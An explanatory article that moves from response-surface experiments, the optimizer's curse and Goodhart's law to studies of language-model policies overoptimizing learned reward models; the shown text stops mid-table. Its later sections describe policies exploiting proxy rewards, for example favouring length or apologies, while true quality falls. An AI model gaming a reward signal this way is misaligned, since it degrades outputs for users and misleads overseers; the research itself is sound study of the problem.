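When the surface is a saddle, or has its peak far from the data, the engineer needs some other way to choose the next setting. In 1959 A.E. Hoerl proposed ridge analysis, which extends steepest ascent to quadratics by finding the highest predicted point at each distance R from the centre. Using a multiplier μ as before, the condition for that point is b + 2Bx − 2μx = 0, or

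(B − μI)x = −b/2

Hoerl stated the method's properties without proof, and Draper (1963) proved them in *"Ridge Analysis" of Response Surfaces*. Finding μ for a chosen R takes a lot of calculation, so Draper recommends choosing μ first, solving the linear equations for x, and then working out R. The solution is the highest point on its sphere whenever μ is larger than every eigenvalue of B, because moving from x to another point x + h on the same sphere changes the prediction by exactly h′(B − μI)h, which is then negative.

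Draper illustrates this with one of Hoerl's surfaces:

ŷ = 80 + 0.1x₁ + 0.2x₂ + 0.2x₁² + 0.1x₂² + x₁x₂

The fitted surface is a saddle, and its larger eigenvalue is 0.652. Setting μ = 1 gives the point (0.20, 0.22), which is 0.3 from the centre and has a prediction of 80.1. With μ = 0.7 the point moves to (1.6, 1.5) and the prediction rises to 83.6. With μ = 0.66 it is at (10.3, 9.3), almost 14 from the centre, and the prediction is 209. Predictions on a saddle have no upper limit, so the engineer has to choose how far to go. Draper regards the fitted model as accurate only within the region of the experiment.

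*Steepest Ascent and Ridge Analysis* applies the method to a chemical reaction with four inputs: ammonia, temperature, water and hydrogen pressure. The experimenters made 25 runs, with each input between −1.4 and +1.4 in coded units, and fitted a quadratic with 15 coefficients. Apart from the constant, only two of these differ significantly from zero. The fitted surface is a saddle. The last column of the table shows the prediction minus two standard errors, which is roughly the lower end of a 95% interval.

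| Distance R | Predicted conversion | Standard error | Prediction minus two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.2 | 8.3 | 23.6 |
| 0.8 | 48.3 | 7.7 | 32.9 |
| 1.4 | 55.6 | 9.6 | 36.5 |
| 1.7 | 59.9 | 12.5 | 35.0 |
| 2.0 | 64.6 | 16.5 | 31.5 |

The prediction rises over the whole range of R, but beyond R = 1.4 the standard error grows so fast that the lower limit starts to fall. The chapter recommends more runs in and around the design region, perhaps centred near the point at R = 1.4, before going farther.

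The recipe recommended at R = 2 is also physically impossible. Its coded water level is −1.83. One coded unit is 200 units of water and the centre is at 300, so the quadratic is giving a prediction for a recipe that contains about −66 units of water.

### An optimum far outside the data

Another example in *Steepest Ascent and Ridge Analysis* has two inputs, A and B, which both run from −1 to +1. The noise is small and every coefficient is highly significant, but the fitted surface has its maximum of 71.2 outside that range, at A = −5.2 and B = −2.7.

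The eigenvalues are −12.7 and −0.51, so the surface is a long ridge, steep on both sides and almost straight along its crest. The crest leaves the square near (−1, 0), where the prediction is 58.6, and keeps rising gently towards the distant maximum. Statisticians call this a rising ridge.

Practitioners follow the direction of such a ridge but don't trust the location of its peak, because the data determine the direction much better. At the centre of the square, the slope along the ridge is 5.9, with a standard error of 0.3, so there is little doubt about which direction is uphill. The distance to the peak along the ridge is the slope divided by twice the curvature, or 5.9/(2 × 0.51) = 5.8, but the curvature has a standard error of roughly 0.4. If the true curvature were half as large, the peak would be twice as far away, and if the surface bent slightly upward, there would be no peak.

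The predicted height is just as uncertain. Its standard error is about 13 at the fitted maximum, compared with 0.7 at the corners of the square. Even the figure of 13 assumes that the surface stays quadratic out to five times the distance anyone has tested. The chapter's advice is to move the next experiment a small distance towards the fitted maximum.

The location can be very uncertain even when the fitted peak is in the middle of the data. In 1954 Box and J.S. Hunter published a way to calculate a confidence region for it. At the true stationary point t the true slopes are all zero, so the estimated slopes there, d(t) = b + 2Bt, should differ from zero only because of noise. The region consists of every point t for which

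d(t)′V(t)⁻¹d(t) ≤ mF

where V(t) is the estimated covariance matrix of those slopes, and F now has m degrees of freedom for the slopes.

In a two-input example from the same chapter, the quadratic explains 84% of the variation in the results and peaks near the centre, at (−0.17, −0.18). The 95% confidence region for the peak's location covers nearly all of the design region and extends beyond it, even though most people would call this a good fit. The surface is so flat near the top that moving 0.6 units from the peak in the flattest direction lowers the prediction by only 0.8, while the noise in a single run is about 1.8. When the chapter repeats the calculation with the much smaller noise from a second data set, where the fit explains 99% of the variation, the confidence region becomes compact.

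A large region can be acceptable if the surface is flat, because many settings are then almost equally good and the engineer can choose the cheapest. But the engineer still can't tell whether the optimum is inside the range of the data.

Box and Hunter's confidence region can also contain saddle points and minima, since the slopes are zero there. In *Confidence Regions for the Location of Response Surface Optima*, Del Castillo, Chen and colleagues therefore calculate a region for the maximum alone. Their software refits the surface to many resampled versions of the data, discards the most extreme sets of coefficients, and finds the highest point of each remaining surface within the experimental limits.

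They applied it to an experiment on a two-component drug. With a quadratic, the confidence region was a thin strip along the edge of the permitted doses. With a more flexible formula, which they considered a better model for these data, the region was in the interior. Each region was calculated as if its formula were right, so it reflects noise but not uncertainty about which formula to use.

### Limits in statistical software

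Physical limits on the inputs don't necessarily keep a search close to the data. *Steepest Ascent and Ridge Analysis* describes a fabric made from three materials, in which the first two may total at most 500 grams. The experiment used between 100 and 150 grams of the first material, but the path of steepest ascent doesn't meet the limit until the first material reaches 329 grams. In principle the engineer could then turn and follow the boundary. The chapter suggests running a new experiment much earlier, at around 200 or 225 grams.

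Some statistical packages can also limit how far a search extrapolates. JMP's *Statistical Details for Extrapolation Control Metrics* (2025) gives two rules for least-squares models. The standard rule rejects any setting with leverage above the highest in the data, and the other rejects any setting with more than three times the average leverage. Users can change both thresholds. For other kinds of model, JMP measures how far a setting is from the centre of the data or from the nearest run.

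Stat-Ease's *Extrapolating a Response Surface Design* explains how to search beyond the tested ranges while keeping the standard error no larger than the highest value at any existing run. For a single least-squares model, this limit is the same as JMP's first rule, because the standard error is proportional to the square root of the leverage. Stat-Ease then suggests adding runs over the wider ranges to improve the model.

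Either package's limit would have stopped the etching engineers before the real process reached 1,040, at 3.6 units from the centre. JMP's first rule ends their path at 1.4 units, where the plane predicts 871, and the second ends it at 2 units, where the plane predicts 918. These limits make sense for someone who will adopt the recommended setting untested, but an engineer who runs a trial at every step can go farther. Minitab's *Path of steepest ascent* tells users to extrapolate and experiment along the path.

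None of these limits detects model bias, since leverage and standard errors both take the formula as given.

### The working rules

Engineers test the formula for lack of fit before they move, take short steps when the direction is uncertain, and check each prediction with a trial. When results stop improving, or when they have gone well outside the original region, they centre a new experiment on the best setting so far. Evolutionary operation builds similar small experiments into normal production.

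NIST publishes a flow chart of the procedure but warns against automating it so fully that the experimenter has no say. Because the procedure relies on judgement, two experts who follow the same principles can end up with very different results, as *Steepest Ascent and Ridge Analysis* acknowledges. Another drawback is that each new local fit makes little use of the earlier, expensive runs.

Box and Liu (1998), in *Product Design with Response Surface Methods*, used the whole procedure to make a paper helicopter stay in the air longer. They first tested eight features on 16 designs, dropping each design four times. The average flight lasted 2.23 seconds. The fitted linear model predicted longer flights with longer wings and a shorter, narrower body, so they built five helicopters along the path of steepest ascent and dropped each one ten times. The third averaged 3.47 seconds, while the fourth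 and fifth had shorter and less consistent flights.

They centred a new experiment near the third helicopter, fitted another plane and followed a second path, which brought the average to about 3.70 seconds. They later found that they had miscalculated this path by changing two inputs in the ratio 8 to 11 instead of 8 to 17. The mistake put the path off by about 11 degrees, which reduced the predicted gain by only 2%. Box and Liu remark that errors in this kind of step-by-step work tend to correct themselves.

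For the third experiment they fitted a quadratic in four inputs. Before interpreting it, they applied a rule that Box and Wetz proposed in 1973. Under this rule, the F ratio, which compares the variation explained by the quadratic with the noise, should be at least four times the value needed for statistical significance. Their ratio was 8.6 times that value, although there was weak evidence of lack of fit.

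The surface Box and Liu fitted was a saddle, not the maximum they had expected. The upward curvature was 3.24, with a standard error of about 0.61, so it was very unlikely to be noise. They built helicopters along both directions in which the surface rose, and both led to flights of more than 4 seconds, almost twice as long as the original design's. The quadratic predicted further gains in either direction, but the measured times peaked and then fell. At the extremes, the helicopters became unstable and their flight times varied widely.

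## Why does the best-looking option usually turn out worse than predicted?

The engineer in NIST's chemical example centered a new experiment on the third setting of the path because its single trial gave the highest of five yields. Part of that yield may have been luck, since a setting is more likely to rank first when noise raises its measured yield. This can happen without extrapolation. An engineer who measures ten settings inside the design region and adopts the one with the highest result should expect a lower result from it next time, even if every measurement was unbiased.

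### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described this effect in decision analysis, where analysts estimate the value of several plans and recommend the highest. Suppose option i has a true value vᵢ and an estimate Vᵢ that is correct on average. Let c be the option with the highest estimate, and k the option that is truly best. Then V_c ≥ V_k and v_c ≤ v_k, so

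V_c − v_c ≥ V_k − v_k

The right-hand side averages zero because k is the best option whatever the estimates turn out to be. The left-hand side, the overestimate of the chosen option, therefore averages at least zero, and more than zero whenever another option has a chance of getting a higher estimate than k.

To see how large the effect can be, suppose all the options are equally good and their estimates have independent normal errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) derives the density of the highest of n estimates as n F(v)ⁿ⁻¹ f(v), where f is the density of one estimate and F(v) is the probability that it falls below v. The average overestimate is the mean of this distribution minus the options' true value.

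| Number of options | Average overestimate of the winner |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 |

The overestimate is largest when the options are equally good. If one option is far better than the rest, it is nearly always chosen, and its estimate is then almost unbiased. Smith and Winkler simulated three options with true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ, but an error in the simulation made the overestimate appear to shrink too quickly as Δ grew. Their correction (Smith and Winkler, 2007) changed the overestimate at Δ = 1 from 0.22 to 0.54 and gave 0.07 at Δ = 3.

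Shared errors also weaken the curse. If every plan for an oil field relies on the same estimate of how much oil there is, a mistake in that estimate raises or lowers the predicted values of all the plans together.

A fitted plane's predictions share errors in this way because they all come from the same few coefficients. If the true surface is a plane, the predicted gain along a path of steepest ascent exceeds the true gain on average by about (m − 1)s_b²/‖b‖ per unit of distance, where m is the number of inputs, s_b is the standard error of each slope and ‖b‖ is the length of the vector of slopes. In the etching experiment, s_b is 12.6 and ‖b‖ is 79.4, so the overestimate is about 2 per unit, or 7 at the third step. With only two inputs, this selection effect is small compared with the standard error at that step, which is 46, and with the effect of curvature, which could have moved the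 result by about 130.

Errors in the fitted slopes matter much more when there are many inputs. Suppose an engineer fits slopes for 100 inputs that have no effect, and each slope has a standard error of 1. The fitted slopes will have a combined length of about 10, so the plane predicts a gain of about 10 for every unit moved in its steepest direction, even though the true surface is flat.

Economists call a close relative of this effect the winner's curse, because the bidder who most overestimates a prize tends to win the auction. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) repeats figures from a review of the subject. In a 1969 sale of Alaskan oil leases, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million. In classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, the average winning bid was $10.01.

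Standard statistical methods don't account for choosing an option because it looked best. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2019), in *Inference on Winners*, point out that when researchers pick the policy that performed best in a trial, both the estimate of its effect and the usual confidence interval are unreliable. The simplest remedy is a confirmation run, which tests the chosen option again. The noise in the new data didn't affect the choice, so the new data give an unbiased estimate of the chosen option, although a different option may still be better.

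### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler also offered a correction that requires no new measurements. It combines each estimate with a prior, which describes how the true values vary before anyone measures them. Write X for an option's true value and Z for an independent error, so that the estimate, or proxy, is X + Z. If both are normal, the expected true value of an option whose proxy equals c is

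E[X | X + Z = c] = E[X] + (c − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var X/(Var X + Var Z)

To prove this, we call the fraction at the end k. The quantity X − k(X + Z) has zero covariance with the proxy, because Cov(X, X + Z) and k Var(X + Z) both equal Var X. For jointly normal variables, zero covariance means independence, so knowing the proxy's value doesn't change the average of X − k(X + Z). Adding back kc gives the formula.

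The correction moves each estimate towards the prior mean, and moves noisier estimates proportionally further. If errors and true values vary equally, k is one half, and an option that scores 4 points above average is probably only 2 points better than average. The corrected figure is the average true value of options with that score, so the option with the highest corrected figure turns out, on average, no worse than predicted.

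Shrinkage can change which option ranks first when some estimates are noisier than others, but if all are equally noisy, it lowers expectations and leaves the ranking the same. Suppose true values average 50 with a standard deviation of 10. An estimate of 70 with a standard error of 10 shrinks to 60, while an estimate of 65 with a standard error of 3 shrinks only to 63.8, so the second option moves ahead.

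The next table shows the effect of stronger selection when the true values are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Standard deviation of error | k | Best of 10: proxy | Best of 10: true value | Best of 1,000: proxy | Best of 1,000: true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.72 | 1.38 | 3.62 | 2.90 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 3.44 | 0.69 | 7.25 | 1.45 |

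In the bottom row, the best-looking of 1,000 options looks five times as good as it is, but it is still about twice as good as the best-looking of 10. Independent normal error reduces the true gain from selection and makes the predicted gain too large, but it never makes the expected true value of the chosen option fall as options are added.

The true values don't have to be normal for this to hold. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives the general condition that the error is independent of the true value and has a log-concave density, meaning that the logarithm of the density is concave. Normal, uniform and exponential errors all qualify. Under this condition, a higher proxy never implies a lower expected true value, whatever the distribution of true values. *Nonparametric Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals* (2026) proves the same for the median and every other quantile.

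In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used the shrinkage formula to interpret experiments with learned rewards. The true reward eventually fell, so they concluded that independent normal noise couldn't be the whole explanation.

### Four types of failure

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides the ways this can happen into four types: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

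Regressional failure is another name for the optimizer's curse. Selecting for a high proxy score also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Height helps, so a tall team will probably be better than a random one, but the tallest candidates are unlikely to be the best players.

Extremal failure happens when selection reaches a region where the relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two versions. In one, the fitted formula was too simple, for example a low-degree polynomial whose missing terms were small in the observed range. The plane fitted to NIST's chemical process failed this way when it predicted a yield of 97% and the trial gave 72%. In the other version, the relation itself changes, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds faster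 than it was built for. Gao and colleagues suggest a similar case for language models. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may learn to reward length and keep doing so after extra length stops helping.

In the two remaining types, the system itself changes. Causal failure occurs when an intervention alters the relation it relied on. For example, someone might use a model of wind speeds to place windmills, which then slow the wind. In adversarial failure, other people exploit the proxy. The usual story is that British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, so people bred cobras.

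*Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal failure to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. It calls regressional failure the easiest type to beat, since Bayesian correction deals with it. Repeating the same measurements also helps against regressional failure, but not against extremal failure. Either could cause a disappointing confirmation run.

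### When the true value rises and then falls

A true objective can rise and then fall as the proxy increases only if the conditions under which shrinkage works fail. One way they can fail is if the error has heavier tails than a normal distribution. Normal errors become rare very quickly as they get larger. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* points out that fewer than 1% of those above four standard deviations also exceed five. An option with a very high proxy is therefore likely to combine some luck with a good true value. Under a power law, an error that has reached 100 is as likely to exceed 200 as one that has reached 10 is to exceed 20, so the highest scores tend to belong to ordinary options with enormous errors.

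*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) gives an example where the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law. The error's standard deviation was only 1/256 of the goal's, but as selection grew stronger, the expected goal first rose and then fell all the way back to the average of unselected options. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this result for independent errors whose tails are sufficiently heavier than those of the true value. It also proves a related theorem about KL penalties.

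If the error is independent of the true value, selection can't push the average true value below its starting point, even when the error is heavy-tailed. An option with a higher true value needs a smaller favorable error to pass any given threshold, so selection never favors worse options over better ones. Kwa and colleagues also found little sign of heavy tails in practice. They used a reward model called Starling to score 16,000 texts from a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model, and the rewards looked roughly normal. This suggests that the errors are light-tailed but doesn't establish it, and they expect real errors to depend on the true value.

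Errors that depend on the input can do much more damage. Suppose 99% of options are ordinary. Their true values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their errors have a standard deviation of 0.5. The other 1% are odd. Their true value is always −2, but they are hard to judge, so their errors have a standard deviation of 3. All the errors are normally distributed, and every estimate is unbiased.

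| Proxy score | Share of odd options at that score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 1.6 |
| 3 | 3% | 2.3 |
| 4 | 23% | 2.0 |
| 5 | 84% | −1.1 |
| 6 | 99% | −2.0 |

About one option in 10,000 scores above 5. The highest-scoring of 100 options will usually be a good ordinary one, but the highest-scoring of 10,000 will usually be an odd one that is much worse than a random choice. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that strong selection can drive the expected value of the goal towards minus infinity. In their construction, the error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of the goal, but its tail is heavier where the goal is worse.

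*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) shows that when the error and the goal are jointly normal, the goal keeps rising with the proxy as long as the goal varies more than the error, even if the two are correlated. But if the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest where the goal is lowest, the goal falls to its minimum as the proxy rises.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated recommendation algorithms for a user whose tastes shift towards whatever the algorithm shows. The proxy underestimated how easily the user would become addicted, but its correlation with the goal across the algorithms was still 0.8. Of the 100,000 algorithms they drew, the one with the highest proxy score, 61,099, had a true score of 986. The best true score available was 56,539.

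Extrapolation can produce the same rise and fall without any randomness. Suppose the true objective is x − 0.25x² and the fitted line is −0.25 + x. An optimizer that follows the line keeps increasing x, which raises the true objective until x = 2 and then lowers it. By x = 4, the true objective is back to its value at x = 0.

### Where the prior and the error model come from

Bayesian correction needs a distribution for the true values and another for the errors, and Ben-Haim asks where these would come from. If there are many similar options, statisticians can estimate the distribution of true values, or prior, from the options themselves, which is called empirical Bayes. *SAGE* (2026) does this for a system that repeatedly tests new prompts for a language model and keeps the best. Combining the winners' measured gains gives a total improvement of 29.4%, which is too optimistic. The correction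 shrinks the gains considerably because the noise was larger than the spread of true effects.

Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) report in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that their version of empirical Bayes reduced the bias in product experiments at Meta and in simulations that substantially violated the method's assumptions. In an earlier version of the paper, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) warned that Bayesian estimates are sensitive to the prior, arguably more so after selection.

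Shrinkage removes only part of the curse if the prior is too wide. In the middle row of the shrinkage table, the best of 1,000 options has a proxy of 4.58 and an expected true value of 2.29. An analyst who thinks the true values have a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1 will multiply the proxy by 0.8 and expect 3.67.

Mistakes in the error model can be worse. In the example with odd options, shrinking every estimate by the same factor would leave the ranking unchanged, so the optimizer would still choose an odd option. The right correction would give every odd option a value of −2, but applying it would require recognizing the odd options and knowing how bad they were.

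This knowledge is hardest to get where there are no data. At x = 4, where the true value is 0, the line fitted to 16 runs predicts 3.75, with a standard error of 0.10 that accounts only for noise. If the engineer's prior for the true value there is normal, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, shrinkage lowers the prediction only to 3.74 because the standard error is so small.

To get a better answer, the engineer has to include possible curvature in the error model. A curvature coefficient shifts the line's prediction at x = 4 by 15 times its size, so the corrected prediction depends heavily on how much curvature the engineer thinks is plausible.

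| Assumed standard deviation of the curvature coefficient | Corrected prediction at x = 4 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.74 |
| 0.10 | 2.40 |
| 0.25 | 0.83 |

The 16 runs, all at −1 or +1, fit each of these assumptions equally well, so the engineer has to choose one without evidence from the measurements.

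## What happens when a language model is optimized against a learned reward?

An engineer who doubts the prediction at x = 4 can run a trial there. Checking a language model the same way is expensive, because measuring a policy's quality at even one stage of training takes many human judgements. To avoid this expense, Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimized policies against the smaller models, and recorded the scores from both the large and smaller models as optimization went on.

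### The gold reward experiment

The large reward model had 6 billion parameters, and the researchers treated its score, the gold reward, as the truth. They had a language model write pairs of responses to a wide range of instructions and always marked the one with the higher gold reward as preferred. This gave them 100,000 comparisons. They kept a tenth for testing and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. In most runs the policy had 1.2 billion parameters, and they optimized it by best-of-n sampling or by PPO without a KL penalty.

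One of their test questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table describes the responses that a proxy with 12 million parameters ranked first as n increased.

| n | Winning response | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
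| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy scores a tornado above the right answer. The gold model also makes mistakes, scoring the pothole slightly above the sponge. The gold reward fluctuates on a single question, but its average over many questions rises smoothly to a peak and then falls, while the proxy reward keeps rising.

### Two formulas and their peaks

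Gao and colleagues measured each policy's distance from the initial policy as d, the square root of its KL divergence from that policy. For best-of-n, they could calculate the divergence directly as log n − (n − 1)/n. Drawing 1,000 responses gives a divergence of 5.9 and a d of 2.4, and drawing 60,000 gives 10.0 and 3.2.

If the initial policy's average reward is set to zero, the gold reward R follows

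R(d) = d(a − b d) for best-of-n

R(d) = d(a − b log d) for PPO

where a and b are positive constants that depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods. To find the best-of-n peak, set the derivative a − 2bd to zero. The peak is at d = a/(2b), and substituting this back gives a height of a²/(4b). For PPO the derivative is a − b log d − b, which is zero when log d = a/b − 1.

| | Best-of-n | PPO |
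|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | a/(2b) | e^(a/b − 1) |
| Gold reward at the peak | a²/(4b) | b e^(a/b − 1) |
| Distance at which the whole gain is lost | 2 times the peak's | 2.7 times the peak's |

With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.25 for best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = 2, which takes about 150 responses per prompt. Losing the whole gain would take about 24 million, so best-of-n degrades a policy slowly as n grows. PPO doesn't slow down in this way, because each update starts from the policy that the last one produced. In these runs, its KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

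The researchers found both formulas by trying several and keeping those that fitted. The PPO formula can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite. They chose the best-of-n formula when they had results only up to n = 1,000. When they later ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, the new gold rewards were close to the formula's predictions. This was a modest extrapolation in terms of d, which grew by only about 30%.

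The two methods can't be compared at equal KL divergence. PPO needs much more divergence to reach its peak gold reward and to go past that peak. Some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting either reward. The methods look more alike when the gold reward is plotted against the proxy reward, though PPO's peak is somewhat higher.

### The size of the model and the amount of data

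Larger proxies led to higher gold rewards. For PPO, the same value of a fit every proxy size, and b fell smoothly as the proxies grew. For best-of-n, both constants changed smoothly with proxy size, so the researchers could predict the peak gold reward for a given proxy.

More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance, which is a loss of 0.693 for a model that gives every response the same score. Averaged over model sizes, the loss was 0.686 with 2,000 comparisons and 0.655 with 8,000. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times lowered it only to 0.684 and didn't change the gold reward. Gao and colleagues warn that the threshold may be the same for all model sizes only in this set-up, because in their internal results larger models needed fewer comparisons to do noticeably better than chance.

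A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold reward than the usual policy and gained less, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also almost the same.

Gao and colleagues interpret the constants as measures of two kinds of error. The proxy reward rises roughly in a straight line with d. Independent normal noise alone would only make the gold reward's line less steep, so they attribute the difference between the proxy's slope and a to selecting for noise. They attribute b, which bends the curve down, mostly to reward models failing outside their training distribution. On this reading, larger reward models have a smaller b because they are more robust outside that distribution. This interpretation is plausible, but they didn't measure the reward models' errors inside and outside the distribution separately.

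### Training without a separate reward model

Some methods train the policy on the comparisons directly, which might seem to remove the problem. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO). It starts from the policy that exactly maximizes the reward minus β times the KL divergence:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

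r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when two responses are compared. DPO puts the remaining expression into the Bradley-Terry loss and trains the policy to minimize that loss. The policy then also serves as a reward model, because its probabilities imply a score for every response.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two similar methods, IPO and SLiC, on the Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues used. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters at seven values of β and had GPT-4 judge how often each model's summaries beat those in the dataset. With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Runs with a weak penalty often performed best after a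 quarter of the training data.

Gao and colleagues' PPO formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fitted them about as well as the formula did. The results are therefore stronger evidence that win rates rise and then fall than that the formula's logarithmic term is correct.

The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest, trained with IPO, showed little or no decline. This is consistent with the finding that policy size made no difference, because in these methods a larger policy is also a larger reward model.

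Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to how little the comparisons determine about the policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, which the reference policy writes equally often. One labeler prefers the first to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and nobody has judged the third. The loss depends only on the ratio between the first two probabilities and is lowest when they are equal. A policy with probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 therefore fits the data as well as one with 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98, although the latter policy nearly always writes the response nobody has judged. The engineer's 16 runs at −1 and +1 likewise left the curvature undetermined.

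To check whether training goes in that direction, the researchers trained a small network on a single comparison between two sequences in a toy problem. All three methods moved a substantial share of the probability to sequences outside the data.

### Newer scaling studies

Several groups have since repeated parts of the experiment with open models. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) found overoptimization with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and a much smaller policy. Repeatedly retraining the reward model reduced the overoptimization but did not eliminate it. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) compared PPO with GRPO, a newer method that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. The peak gold reward was 1.20 with PPO and 1.27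 with GRPO.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supplied what the original study lacked, a formula for the effect of data. They consider responses whose true rewards are independent and normal with standard deviation σ. An optimizer has M comparisons and may move at most a KL divergence of K from the reference policy. If a fraction p of all responses is relevant to a given prompt, the average gain is at most

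σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The first limit comes from an inequality in information theory, which bounds the gain by K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. Minimizing this bound over t gives σ√(2K), so the gain grows at most in proportion to d. The second limit comes from counting responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons give the optimizer no information about other responses. The best of N normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean, and here N is at most about 2pM.

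To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They fitted each proxy to M comparisons, with M between 600 and 300,000, and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n could reach with up to 8,192 responses. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this reward, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The square root of log M fit clearly better than log M only for the larger proxies. Under either fit, the reward rises slowly with more data. Increasing M 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises √(log M) by 40%.

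In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026), the reward model is a language model that reads two short stories and picks the better one. The gold model, which had 32 billion parameters, was trained on Reddit votes. The researchers then trained smaller judges on its verdicts. Some judges wrote out their reasoning before deciding, and others answered immediately. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often on human-written stories, but when the judges were used to train policies, the ones that answered immediately gave the higher peak in seven of eight matched comparisons.

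The decline could be large. With a 4-billion-parameter policy and a reasoning judge of the same size, the policy's gold rating peaked at 803 and ended at 501. On the usual Elo scale, that drop means the gold model would rate the peak policy's story above the final policy's about 85% of the time. A policy trained with an off-the-shelf judge ended higher, at 542.

In the original study, Gao and colleagues found what they called weak evidence that reward models with equal loss on held-out comparisons stand up equally well to optimization. Later results weaken that suggestion. Raychev and colleagues saved a reasoning judge at several points in its training, and the version that agreed with the gold model 79.2% of the time trained a better policy than a later version that agreed more often. Rafailov and colleagues likewise found that, among models of the same size, accuracy had almost no relation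 to the quality of the policy.

The effect of policy size is less settled. With a reasoning judge, Raychev and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130, their 4-billion-parameter policy around step 320, and their two smaller policies around step 460, near the end of training. Gao and colleagues compared peaks by KL divergence, not by training step, so Raychev and colleagues' larger policies may have reached the same divergence in fewer steps.

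### Is the decline extrapolation?

There is good evidence that reward models learn rules that stop working outside their training data, such as a preference for longer responses. In other experiments, Gao and colleagues saw optimized policies write very long answers to questions that called for short ones. Rafailov and colleagues measured how much of the implied reward could be predicted from length alone, and found that smaller models relied on length much more. A length penalty changed the curve but did not prevent the decline, so length can't be the only such feature. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies.

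*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits the reward into true acceptability and a spurious part. It shows that if the relation between the two changes after the data are collected, optimization can lower the rate of acceptable responses, even though the reward predicted acceptability well in training. Wang and colleagues note that training the policy can itself cause this change.

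Label noise is a poor alternative explanation for the fall in gold reward, because the reward fell in the original experiment even though the gold model's labels contained no noise. When Aouad and colleagues drew noisy labels instead, 33.6% of them were reversed, but √(log M) still explained about 95% of the variation in the peaks.

The best-of-n results are harder to explain by extrapolation. Best-of-n only chooses among responses that the reference policy generated, and in the original experiment the gold reward fell even though that policy had also generated the training pairs.

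To see how this can happen, rank all the reference policy's responses to a prompt by proxy reward and let u, between 0 and 1, be a response's position in the ranking. Let q(u) be the average true quality at that position. The winner among n responses has position u with density n uⁿ⁻¹, so its average quality is

∫ q(u) n uⁿ⁻¹ du

Suppose q(u) = u for the bottom 99% of responses and 0 for the top 1%. This proxy orders 98% of random pairs correctly.

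| n | Average true quality of the winner |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.81 |
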